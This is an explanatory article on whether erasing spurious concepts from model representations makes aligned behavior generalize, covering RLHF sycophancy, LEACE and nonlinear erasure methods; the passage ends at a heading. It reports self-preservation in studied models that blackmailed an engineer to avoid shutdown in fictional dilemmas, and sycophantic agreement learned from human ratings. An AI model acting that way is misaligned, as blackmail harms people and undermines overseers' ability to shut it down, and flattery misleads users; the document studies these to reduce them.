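# Does Removing Spurious Concepts from Representations Make Aligned Behavior Generalize?

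## What is a spurious concept, and when does aligned behavior generalize?

A machine-learning model is a program that learns its behavior from examples. Developers collect inputs, label each with the answer they want, and adjust the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit the labels. A model can reach the right answers by relying on a property that merely accompanied them in the training data, and it will then fail on inputs where that property no longer accompanies the right answer. This is a problem for alignment, which means getting AI systems to behave as their developers intend, because good behavior that relies on the wrong property looks the same during training as good behavior that relies on the right one. One proposed remedy is to find the accidental property inside the model and remove it, or to train the model so that its outputs stay the same when the property changes.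 How often the good behavior then continues in new conditions is an open question.

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with a thought experiment. Most photographs of cows show green pasture, and most photographs of camels show desert. A model trained on such photographs to tell the animals apart does well on similar ones but fails on a cow on a beach, because it learned to sort green landscapes from beige ones.

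The landscape is a *spurious concept*, a property that predicts the training label but should not determine the behavior, and whose link to the label can change. The animal's shape is a *core feature*, a property the behavior should depend on. The move from pastures to beaches is a *distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the data the model is later used on.

The usual way of training does little to prevent this. *Plain training*, or empirical risk minimization (ERM), pools all the training data and looks for the rule with the lowest average error. If landscape predicts the label, using landscape lowers the error, and nothing in the method favors shape. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) surveys when plain training tends to learn the spurious concept. Sometimes the spurious concept is easier to learn, and sometimes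 the core feature is noisier, which makes the spurious concept the better predictor in the training data. Very large models are even more prone to this because they can memorize the few training examples in which the spurious concept gives the wrong answer.

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, but that definition fits this problem badly. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, give the example of tides and moonlight. Both follow the phase of the moon and neither causes the other, yet a model that predicted the tide from the brightness of the night would probably keep working. Their survey of the machine-learning literature found very few papers that relied on a causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, because it failed on new data, because a human would not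 use it, or because it could do harm. All four objections apply to a well-known pneumonia detector that relied on a metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray, in a slightly different position at each hospital. In other cases only some of these objections apply, and whether the correlation counts as spurious depends on what the developer wanted. Steinmann and colleagues point out that the background of a bird photograph is spurious if the task is to classify the bird by its own features, but relevant if the task is to classify it by habitat. The data alone therefore cannot determine which concept to remove.

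### Agreement as a spurious concept

Language assistants such as chatbots learn partly from human ratings. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) describes this procedure, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare several responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. A *reward model* learns from these choices to score responses, and developers then tune the assistant to produce responses that score highly.

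If raters like being agreed with, the score will partly track agreement, and the assistant may drift toward *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. There is decent evidence that raters do like agreement. Sharma and colleagues had a language model describe 15,000 pairs of responses in terms of 23 features and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and raters rewarded truthfulness too. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng and colleagues, 2025), participants had more trust in both the competence and the integrity of a sycophantic model.

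Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a tilt in the ratings becomes a tilt in behavior. For light tuning, the change in how often the assistant agrees with a false belief is roughly

change in agreement ≈ β × Cov(agreement, reward),

where β is the strength of the tuning and the covariance runs over the responses that the untuned model would give. If agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones, tuning produces more agreement. To see how often that is so, they took questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a given one, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them all with public reward models. Agreement came out ahead on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. That is a lot, though it also means that correction won on most of them.

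In a more recent study, *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred the more agreeable of two responses more often than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in one dataset of human preferences, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in a third. It was often largest where the user was right, and agreeing with a user who is right is reasonable. But a model can learn a spurious concept even from reasonable choices, because, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues add, a dataset full of valid claims can reward agreement for good reasons and still teach a model a broader link between agreement and reward.

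### A worked example

A small calculation shows how strong the pull can be. Suppose a rater labels an assistant's answers good or bad, half of them each way. Each answer is either accurate or not, and either agrees with the user or does not. Accuracy matches the label 75% of the time, meaning that accurate answers get "good" and inaccurate ones "bad" in three cases out of four. Agreement matches the label 85% of the time. Given the label, the two properties are independent. (The example treats all agreement as spurious, which the evidence above shows to be a simplification.)

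A reward model has to predict the label from these two properties. When both indicate the same label, the model can predict that label. When they conflict, as with an accurate answer that contradicts the user, it must follow one of them. Agreement is right and accuracy wrong in 0.85 × 0.25 = 21.25% of all answers, and the reverse is true in 0.75 × 0.15 = 11.25%. The best rule therefore follows agreement in every conflict, which means it uses agreement alone and predicts the label correctly 85% of the time. Accuracy has no influence on the prediction, even though it carries information about the label.

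Now suppose conditions change so that agreement matches the label only 10% of the time, while accuracy still matches it 75% of the time. This could happen if most users had mistaken beliefs and expert raters marked down answers that agreed with those beliefs.

| What matches the label | Share in training | Share after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Both accuracy and agreement | 63.75% | 7.5% |
| Accuracy only | 11.25% | 67.5% |
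| Agreement only | 21.25% | 2.5% |
| Neither | 3.75% | 22.5% |
| **Score of the agreement rule** | **85%** | **10%** |
| **Score of the accuracy rule** | **75%** | **75%** |

The rule that plain training favors falls from 85% to 10%, far below a coin toss, while a rule that uses accuracy alone stays at 75%. These percentages come from Colored MNIST, a test with colored digits that Arjovsky and colleagues introduced.

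Other rules score higher than the accuracy rule in both sets of conditions. The agreement rule scores ten points higher during training, and after the shift a model could score 90% by predicting the opposite of what agreement suggests. The advantage of the accuracy rule is that its score stays the same when conditions change. Over a mix of cases from both conditions, the agreement rule has the better average only when more than about 87% of the cases resemble training.

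### Concepts inside the model

Removing agreement from a real model requires first finding it there. A neural network passes each input through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a long list of numbers, or vector, which is the model's *representation* of the input. One can picture this vector as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where some concepts seem to correspond to directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) describes an early finding that probably helped make this idea prominent. The vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is close to "man" minus "woman", as though a single direction represented gender.

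The simplest way to find a *concept direction* is to subtract averages. Collect inputs where the concept is present and inputs where it is absent, and compute

w = (average representation with the concept) − (average representation without it).

If the two averages were (3, 1) and (1, 1) in two dimensions, the direction w would be (2, 0), and the concept would lie entirely along the first axis. Researchers can add a multiple of w to a representation to strengthen the concept, or remove the representation's component along w, which is a simple case of *concept erasure*.

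Lee and colleagues list several concepts that models store in other shapes, such as days of the week, which lie on a circle. A linear predictor (a weighted sum of the vector's entries) can also miss information that is present if researchers choose the wrong concept to look for. Researchers who studied a model that had learned the board game Othello first used linear predictors to read off from its representations whether a square held a black or a white piece, and got 62–75% accuracy. When they instead predicted whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, accuracy rose to 99%.

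### Three conditions for removal to work

Removal makes good behavior generalize only if three conditions hold. Each can fail separately, so it helps to name them.

**Identification** means that researchers target the concept that causes the problem. This is hard for sycophancy. If a model agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 = 5, the agreement is sycophantic, but if the user says 6, it is genuine. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) computed a direction for each kind of agreement and measured the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. In one model, the cosine fell from about 0.99 in the early layers to 0.07 by layer 25. Strengthening the sycophantic direction in the later layers made the model agree with more false claims and had little effect on genuine agreement. Erasing a direction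 taken from an early layer would presumably damage both kinds of agreement.

**Removal** means that the model can no longer use the concept. Erasing one direction in the representation does not ensure this if the model also stores the concept along a curve or can infer it from other information.

For aligned behavior to generalize after a spurious concept is removed, the model must replace that concept with the one the developers wanted. This happens in the worked example because accuracy is the only concept left once agreement is gone. Real data offer more options. Suppose the length of an answer also matched the label 80% of the time, independently of accuracy. With agreement gone, plain training would then settle on length instead of accuracy. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a small experiment with the same structure, in which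 a network was trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Three rules fit the training data: the object's shape, its location in the picture, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. The network learned location. Removing location would not guarantee that it learned shape, because it could still use the number of white pixels.

### Three kinds of test

The evidence on whether a method worked comes from tests, which differ a good deal in what they can detect.

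A *same-kind test* uses new examples from the same source as the training data. Most benchmark scores come from same-kind tests. Such a test can detect memorization of the training examples but not reliance on a spurious concept, because the correlation from training also holds in the test. In Geirhos and colleagues' example of stars and moons, all three rules pass as long as the test pictures follow the same pattern as the training pictures. In the worked example, the agreement rule scores 85% on a same-kind test and the accuracy rule scores 75%, so choosing by test score would select the wrong rule.

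A *reversed-cue test* reverses the correlation between a cue and the label, as in the shift from 85% to 10%. *Spawrious* (2023), an image benchmark, evaluates classifiers by reversing the link between backgrounds and labels. Such a test exposes reliance on the cue that the testers chose to reverse, but it may miss reliance on another cue. For example, a reward model that had switched from agreement to length could pass a reversed-agreement test if length still correlated with the label.

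A *new-setting test* changes the task or the situation itself, so many things change at once, including some that nobody listed beforehand. This test is closest to what people mean when they hope that aligned behavior will generalize. Success on a same-kind test is weak evidence of success on a new-setting test, because many rules fit the training data equally well and get the same results on a same-kind test, but give different results in a new setting.

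*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of this in language models. It studied Anthropic models that sometimes behaved badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted temptation cut the rate of bad behavior only from 22% to 15%. Training on responses that also gave ethical reasons cut it to about 3%, and a larger set of them cut it to about 1%. But training on cases so close to the test did not reduce misbehavior in separate automated audits. A much smaller dataset, in which a *user* faces the dilemma and the assistant gives advice, did as well on the original test and better on the audits.

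Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the original problem to gaps in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and barely covered situations where a model uses software tools on its own. If they are right, this was a failure in a new setting with no spurious concept to remove, so even a method that met all three conditions might not have fixed it.

Rewarding good behavior in one domain can still improve a model's behavior in others. In June 2026, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues reported in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* that they had replaced 5% of a model's training data with conversations about health and rewarded beneficial behavior in them. The model improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception. This is the opposite of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow bad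 task makes a model behave badly in many other situations. A version trained with conversations from many domains beat a comparable baseline on 44 of 53 outside evaluations and did significantly worse on 3. But across the OpenAI models they compared, a model's rank on one alignment evaluation was a poor guide to its rank on another. The average rank correlation between evaluations was 0.107, where 1 would mean that every evaluation put the models in the same order.

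## How is a concept erased from a representation, and what does that guarantee?

The simplest way to erase a concept is to subtract a representation's component along the concept direction w. With w scaled to length 1, the edit to a representation x is

x′ = x − (x·w)w.

In the earlier example, the averages (3, 1) and (1, 1) both become (0, 1), so a linear predictor can no longer use the difference between them.

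*Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced the first method to become popular, iterative null-space projection (INLP). INLP trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, then removes the direction the classifier used, leaving only its null space, the directions that don't affect its output. It repeats this with new classifiers until no linear classifier does much better than guessing. In tests on word embeddings, which are vectors that represent single words, a linear classifier could at first separate male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds of INLP, linear accuracy fell to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

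Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, repeated these experiments and found that a single projection along the mean difference was as effective as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP. The mean difference depends on every point, whereas the direction found by an INLP classifier depends mostly on the points at the outer edge of each group. Removing that direction can therefore leave a large difference among the points further in. Using fewer projections also does less harm, since each one deletes a dimension that may hold useful information. After the single projection, a small neural network still recovered gender 81.6% of the time, so the method had much the same weakness as INLP.

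### The equal-means condition

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, worked out exactly when linear erasure succeeds. A representation x *linearly guards* a concept z if no linear predictor b + Ax achieves a lower average loss than the best constant guess, which ignores x altogether. The definition covers every convex loss, a family that includes the ones developers normally use to train linear classifiers. Belrose and colleagues proved that three statements are equivalent:

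1. x linearly guards z.
2. The average of x is the same in every group that z defines.
3. Every coordinate of x has zero covariance with z.

That equal averages are enough follows from Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. Take any linear predictor f(x) = b + Ax and any convex loss L. Within a group z,

E[L(f(x), z) | z] ≥ L(E[f(x) | z], z) = L(b + A·E[x | z], z) = L(b + A·E[x], z).

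The first equality holds because f is linear, and the second because the group's average equals the overall average. The last expression is the loss of a predictor that always outputs b + A·E[x]. Averaging over the groups shows that this constant predictor does at least as well as f. Conversely, if the averages differ, logistic regression can lower its loss by putting a small weight on the direction in which they differ.

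The link to covariance takes one line. Let zⱼ be 1 for members of group j and 0 for everyone else. Then

Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zⱼ = 1) · (E[xᵢ | zⱼ = 1] − E[xᵢ]),

which is zero exactly when the group's average matches the overall one. The equivalence also explains why the single projection worked so well for Haghighatkhah and colleagues, since it makes the two averages equal.

### The LEACE formula

Many edits make the averages equal, including the useless one that sets every representation to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that does so with the smallest average squared change to the representation:

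r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x]).

Reading from the right, the formula first subtracts the average from x and applies W, which *whitens* the data so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates correlate. P then *projects* the whitened vector onto the directions that covary with the concept. W⁺ *unwhitens* the projection, and LEACE subtracts the result from x. An input equal to the average doesn't change, much as in affine concept editing, which moves inputs to a fixed average value along the concept direction.

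A two-dimensional example shows what whitening is for. Let x₁ and x₂ have mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and let the concept covary only with x₁. Orthogonal projection sets x₁ to 0, so the point (2, 1) becomes (0, 1). The mean squared change is the variance of x₁, which is 1.

This throws away more than it needs to. Because the coordinates correlate, x₂ predicts part of x₁, and the best linear guess is 0.5·x₂. That part is harmless, since x₂ has no covariance with the concept. Whitening takes account of the correlation by turning the concept's direction from (1, 0) to about (0.97, −0.26). The component along this new direction, once unwhitened, is (x₁ − 0.5·x₂, 0). Subtracting it gives

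r(x₁, x₂) = (0.5·x₂, x₂),

so (2, 1) becomes (0.5, 1). The mean squared change is now the variance of x₁ − 0.5·x₂, which is 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75.

In large representations, LEACE can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues erased part of speech (18 categories, such as noun and verb) from BERT, an older language model, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP had removed 360 after 20 rounds, and a linear classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. SPLINCE, a later variant of LEACE, also requires the edit to preserve the representation's covariance with the task label.

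### What a nonlinear predictor can still find

Two groups can have equal averages and still differ in ways that a nonlinear predictor can detect. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and the concept is present when they have the same sign. A third coordinate, x₃, records the concept directly as +1 or −1. Only x₃ covaries with the concept, so LEACE sets it to 0. The two groups then have identical averages, and logistic regression can do no better than a constant guess. But the product x₁·x₂ is still +1 when the concept is present and −1 when it is absent, so a predictor that can multiply recovers the concept every time. This is the XOR problem, the standard example of a pattern that no linear rule captures.

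Linear guardedness is defined in terms of loss, so a linear rule can still have useful accuracy when its loss is no better than that of a constant guess. In the example, the rule "present if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1" is right in three of the four equally likely cases. Ordinary training would not find this rule, because it minimizes a convex loss, but someone could find it by choosing the threshold by hand.

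This matters more for a language model than for a simple classifier, because the layers after an edit are nonlinear and could in principle rebuild the concept from the information that remains.

### Erasing at every layer

One response is to erase the concept again at each layer where it might reappear, which Belrose and colleagues call *concept scrubbing*. They fit LEACE to the representations at the first layer, edit them, pass the edited versions to the second layer, fit LEACE there, and continue through the last layer. Each edit changes what the later layers receive, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model could miss part of the concept. INLP is too destructive for this, because applying it at several layers reduces a model's output to gibberish.

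"LEACE: Perfect Linear Concept Erasure in Closed Form" scrubbed part of speech from seven language models and measured their prediction error on text in bits per byte (lower is better). LLaMA 13B's error rose from 0.66 to 1.84. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.66, so the damage came from losing the concept, and the model evidently relies on part of speech. Scrubbing with SAL, an orthogonal projection method, raised the error to 3.26, which is worse than predicting each word fragment from its frequency alone (2.90). Using only SAL would therefore have overestimated how much the model depends on part of speech.

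Part of speech is a very broad concept, though, and we learn little from a rise in prediction error about whether scrubbing changes a particular behavior as intended. Belrose and colleagues wanted tests with narrower concepts and behavioral measures. They also wondered whether a model trained with scrubbing would learn to store the concept in a nonlinear form that the eraser cannot remove.

### How much a perfect eraser can keep

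A perfect eraser would defeat every predictor, linear or not. This is easy to achieve by deleting everything, so the interesting quantity is how much else can survive. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a bound in terms of information. Write H(x | z) for the number of bits it takes, on average, to specify the representation x when the concept z is already known, and I(r(x); x) for the number of bits that the erased version reveals about the original. If r(x) reveals nothing about z, then

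I(r(x); x) ≤ H(x | z).

The eraser can keep at most the information that the representation holds beyond the concept. The derivation of this limit assumes that there are finitely many possible representations and that each belongs to only one concept group.

Suppose a biography is equally likely to describe a female nurse, a female surgeon, a male nurse or a male surgeon. It takes two bits to specify which, and one of those bits is gender, so a perfect eraser can keep one bit. For example, it can map both kinds of nurse to *a* and both kinds of surgeon to *b*.

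An eraser can reach the bound and still produce a representation that a later predictor can't use, because the bound measures only how much information survives. For example, an eraser that maps female nurses and male surgeons to *a*, and male nurses and female surgeons to *b*, hides gender completely and keeps one bit. But *a* means "nurse" for women and "surgeon" for men, so nobody could tell the profession from the symbol alone.

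Perfect erasure is also often unattainable. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* constructs erasers that achieve it when the groups have the same distribution up to a relabeling, as in the example. If 90% of the women but only half of the men were nurses, a symbol for "nurse" would reveal something about gender. A perfect eraser would then have to randomize some of its outputs and lose information. Building one also requires knowing each group's distribution, which for real representations has to be estimated from samples. In tests on synthetic data, LEACE and INLP kept much of the information but leaked the concept, while two nonlinear methods hid the concept but lost much of the other information.

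Belrose and colleagues had made the stronger conjecture that no practical method can hide a concept from every nonlinear predictor without severely damaging the representation, unless one knows in detail how the data were generated. A representation might encode the concept cryptographically, in which case finding it, let alone removing it, would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Nonlinear erasure in practice

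Practical methods try only to defeat the nonlinear predictors that people are likely to train. Some early ones mapped the representation into a richer space of features and erased the concept linearly there. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) point out in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* that this protects only against predictors that are linear in that space. Their method, Obliviator, trains a series of networks to reduce a measure of statistical dependence. With a suitable choice of features, this measure is zero only if the representation and the concept are independent.

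*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, July 2026) assumes that the representations of natural inputs lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that pushes a representation off this surface is likely to damage other concepts, so MANCE tries to move along it. In each round, a small neural network predicts the concept, and MANCE computes the direction in which that prediction changes fastest for each representation. It then finds the main directions in which the representation's nearest unedited neighbors vary, and keeps only the part of the edit that lies along them. Each step is at most a tenth of the average distance to those neighbors. MANCE runs for 60 rounds, with a new network every eighth round, because removing the most obvious traces of a concept can expose fainter ones. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and a second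 linear step that reduces the largest differences in variance between the groups.

Avitan and colleagues tested this in 119 settings. Thirty-nine were text settings, which paired each of 13 language models (0.5 to 27 billion parameters) with each of three concepts (sycophancy, gender and safety). The other 80 used photographs of faces, with 40 attributes to erase and two sets of control attributes for each. They measured leakage as the accuracy of a new neural network, or *probe*, trained to read the concept from the edited representations, minus the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. They measured damage as the loss of accuracy on a control concept, such as profession when the target was gender. The table gives the text results for edits that lowered control accuracy by at most 3 percentage points. The denominators in the last column vary because some methods exceeded that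 limit in some settings.

| Method | Average leakage (percentage points) | Settings at chance |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 5 of 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 7 of 39 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ with unconstrained steps | 9.8 | 11 of 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 32 of 37 |

The fourth row is the best evidence for the manifold idea, because the edits there can go in any direction while the rest of the procedure stays the same. For sycophancy, the two linear steps alone were enough, lowering the probe's accuracy to 56.3%, compared with 56.0% for always guessing the most common answer. For gender, the linear steps left 14.8 points of leakage, which MANCE cut to 1.0.

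These results are strong, but both measures are probe accuracies, and the test examples came from the same datasets as the training examples. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed type of probe cannot guarantee that other predictors will fail to recover the concept. For each method, they also reported the round with the lowest leakage on the test examples, which probably favors methods with many rounds to choose from. The results don't measure whether a model with sycophancy erased in this way would correct its users more often.

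*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, October 2026) introduces an erasure method backed by a theorem. The method trains one network to produce an erased representation and a second to rebuild the original from that representation and the concept's value. If the second network can rebuild the original perfectly, the erased representation must keep everything in the original other than the concept. If the erased representation is also independent of the concept, no predictor can recover the concept from it. On BERT's representations of short online biographies, the method kept accuracy at predicting profession at about 74% while reducing accuracy at predicting gender to about 56%, roughly chance. At the same level of gender accuracy, Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 61%, even with access to the profession labels.

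The theorem assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the representation, and real training does not reach perfect reconstruction or perfect independence. A spurious concept is correlated with the training label, and so most likely with the core features too, which would violate the assumption. In a simulation, small departures from independence did little harm. Simai and colleagues still warn that erasure "is not a fairness guarantee", and that erasing too little can create a false sense of protection.

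### From the fitted data to new data

All of these guarantees hold for a particular distribution of inputs. LEACE computes its averages and covariances from a sample, so it makes the group averages exactly equal on that sample and only approximately equal elsewhere. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe fitted and tested on the same sample will score at chance by construction, so its failure is no evidence that the eraser works on other inputs. A probe tested on held-out examples is more informative, but it is usually still a same-kind test.

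Guardedness is also an average over the whole dataset. Ravfogel et al. (2020) noted that a dataset can be guarded for gender even though a classifier restricted to nurses can still recover gender. He et al. found this in hospital data. After erasure with LEACE, an attacker using representations of chest X-rays was worse at guessing which patients had a chest tube than someone who knew only the diagnosis. Among patients with the same diagnosis, though, the attacker could still use the representations to predict who had a tube.

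*A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing* (2023) reports that representations edited with LEACE still carried some information about the concept in counterfactual tests. Spurious correlations in the data used to fit LEACE may have caused this, or the model may have encoded the concept nonlinearly. The tests could not distinguish between these explanations.

A classifier can still treat men and women differently after gender has been linearly erased from its input. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of biographies, which a classifier then used to predict profession. Before erasure, the typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier correctly predicted their profession was 0.198. Erasure cut the gap to 0.084 and lowered accuracy by two points. When they refitted the classifier to the erased representations, accuracy rose by 0.8 points and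 the gap widened to 0.158. The linear guarantee applied to both classifiers. It forces a linear score to have the same average for men and women overall but allows differences within each profession, and the refitted classifier presumably made more use of those differences.

The XOR example shows how the guarantee can fail when the mix of inputs changes. After erasure, x₁ alone is useless for predicting the concept, because it matches the concept when x₂ is +1 and is its opposite when x₂ is −1, and the two cases are equally common. If the model moves to a setting where x₂ is +1 in 90% of inputs, the linear rule "predict x₁" is right 90% of the time, even though the model encodes the concept exactly as before. A developer could restore the guarantee by refitting the eraser, but that would require noticing the change and collecting new examples labeled with the concept.

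## What is lost when the spurious concept overlaps with the task?

A spurious concept usually overlaps with the core features because both predict the task label. An eraser that removes whatever predicts the concept will also remove some of the core features. If most of the nurses in a dataset are women, erasing gender can also erase some of the information about profession.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this can happen even when a probe could find the concept perfectly well without the core features. Their proof makes four assumptions, most of which favor the probe:

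1. The concept and the core features occupy separate coordinates of the representation.
2. A linear rule that uses only the concept's coordinates classifies every training example correctly.
3. The probe is a max-margin classifier. Of all the rules that separate the two groups, it picks the one with the widest gap between its boundary and the nearest points. (Logistic regression approaches the same rule if it trains for long enough on separable data.)
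4. Among the points nearest the ideal probe's boundary, the core features also separate the two groups.

Under these assumptions, the probe always puts some weight on the core features, because tilting the boundary toward those features increases its distance from the nearest points. The other points are far enough from the boundary that the tilt doesn't reduce the margin.

An example with six people is enough to show what is lost. In the table, the first coordinate represents gender (positive for women) and the second represents profession (positive for nurses).

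| Person | Before | After one projection |
|---|---|---|
| Woman, nurse | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Woman, nurse | (3, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Woman, surgeon | (3, −1) | (2, −2) |
| Man, surgeon | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Man, surgeon | (−3, −1) | (−1, 1) |
| Man, nurse | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) |

A gender probe that uses only the first coordinate classifies everyone correctly, and the nearest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that weights both coordinates equally also classifies everyone correctly, but its nearest points are at distance 1.41, so max-margin training selects it. The last column shows the result after INLP removes that probe's direction, (1, 1).

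Suppose that before the projection, a classifier predicted profession from the sign of the second coordinate. It did not use gender and was right about all six people. After the projection, the second coordinate equals half of (profession − gender), so the same classifier depends on gender. It is right only about the female surgeon and the male nurse, is wrong about two others, and makes no prediction for the last two. A second projection would remove the one remaining dimension and put everybody at (0, 0).

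LEACE doesn't use a probe, but it has the same problem. It removes the direction of the difference between the average woman and the average man, which here is (4.67, 0.67) and so also points partly toward profession.

### Erasing a concept that the classifier never used

To test this on real models, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on data in which the spurious concept took only one value. The classifiers could not benefit from using the concept, so erasing it should not change their behavior. In one task, the classifier detected whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was negation words. Two other tasks used tweets, with the author's gender or race as the concept. In a fourth, synthetic task, the classifier detected number words, and the concept was sentence length.

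INLP failed this test on all four. In the contradiction task, it reduced the classifier to random guessing at every nonzero correlation between task and concept. Accuracy on the tweets fell below 60%. Accuracy in the synthetic task also fell to 50%, reaching it sooner when the correlation was stronger.

Stopping INLP early, as its users often do, was also harmful because the classifier came to rely on a concept it had previously ignored, as in the example. When sentence length matched the task label in 80% of the synthetic examples, accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. At that point, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before erasure began.

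Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the representation so that a probe for the concept fails. It reduced reliance on negation words in the contradiction task without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on the tweets. This is partly because a probe's accuracy is a poor measure of whether the concept has been removed. If the concept matches the task label 80% of the time, a probe can reach 80% accuracy on a representation that contains only the core features. A representation that keeps some of the concept also lets a probe reach 80%, and may serve the task better during training.

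The theory covers only frozen representations and max-margin training, though the experiments did not depend on those restrictions. The total collapse under INLP is probably due largely to the number of projections. The harm from a single projection has to be measured, and the results for LEACE below are not encouraging.

### Irrelevant and necessary features

So far the overlap has been an accident of the data, and a better sample could in principle remove it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe a harder case, where the task itself depends on the supposedly spurious feature. They use two quantities from the study of causation:

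- The *probability of necessity* is how often the label would change if one replaced the feature with something else that fits the context.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is how often adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for predicting sentiment. Replacing Spielberg's name with another director's leaves a favorable review favorable, so a model should ignore the name. Negation, however, is necessary for detecting contradictions. A sentence saying that a sum will not grow contradicts one saying that it compounds over time, but the contradiction disappears if "not" is removed. Negation is still far from sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. A model shouldn't predict "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, but it can't do the task without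 detecting the word.

Joshi and colleagues used INLP to erase an irrelevant feature and a necessary one from RoBERTa-large, an older language model, and compared the effects. The task was to judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the first implies the second. Erasing the irrelevant feature, a "!!" that the researchers had added to some sentences, had no significant effect on accuracy. The necessary feature was word overlap between the two sentences, which matters because changing a shared word usually changes whether the first sentence implies the second. Erasing it took around 300 rounds and greatly reduced accuracy on the hardest group, pairs that share many words but where the first sentence doesn't imply the second.

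Three hundred projections will remove a lot besides word overlap, so the size of the drop is hard to interpret. Its direction is still informative, because the training data for this experiment were balanced to make the feature and the label independent. Erasure therefore hurt performance even without the accidental correlation behind Kumar and colleagues' result.

Balancing the data, a milder remedy, left word overlap in the representation but made "!!" harder to extract. A probe detected word overlap with 91.5% accuracy after balanced training, compared with 90.5% after plain training. Finding a concept in a representation is therefore weak evidence that the model misuses it, at least for concepts the task needs.

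Testing is also harder when the task needs the feature. Testers can change a director's name and check that the prediction stays the same, but changing word overlap should change the prediction. They have to hold overlap fixed and vary the rest of the sentence instead, which introduces new difficulties. On high-overlap pairs where the first sentence does not imply the second, RoBERTa-large was right 93.6% of the time when the pairs came from its usual benchmark and 56.2% when they came from a challenge set built to expose reliance on overlap. Some of that gap may come from the challenge set's use of constructions that are rare in the training data, such as the passive voice.

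### Is agreement with the user necessary?

The same test gives two different results for agreement, depending on how one changes the agreement. Suppose a user claims that 18 − 12 = 6 and the assistant agrees. Making the assistant disagree turns a good answer into a bad one, so agreement looks necessary. Like negation, agreement isn't sufficient, because its effect depends on something else, here whether the user is right.

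If the user's claim changes to 5 while the assistant's answer stays at 6, the answer no longer agrees with the user but is just as good as before. Under this change, agreement is as irrelevant as the director's name.

The second change is closer to what people object to in sycophancy, which is that the user's opinion affects the verdict on a question it has no bearing on. Erasing agreement altogether removes much more. To score a reply such as "yes, that's right", a reward model needs to represent both whether the reply endorses the claim and whether the claim is true. Without the first, it could not distinguish a correct endorsement from a wrong denial.

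Even the user's opinion is sometimes relevant. A user who says which of two drafts they prefer, or where it hurts, gives information that a good answer should use. It therefore makes sense to remove something narrower than agreement, perhaps the separate sycophantic direction that Vennemeyer and colleagues found in later layers. Correlated data can still distort the estimate of that direction. If the sycophantic examples differ from the others in another way, such as having less knowledgeable users or easier questions, the estimated direction will include that difference too.

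### Estimating the concept and the task together

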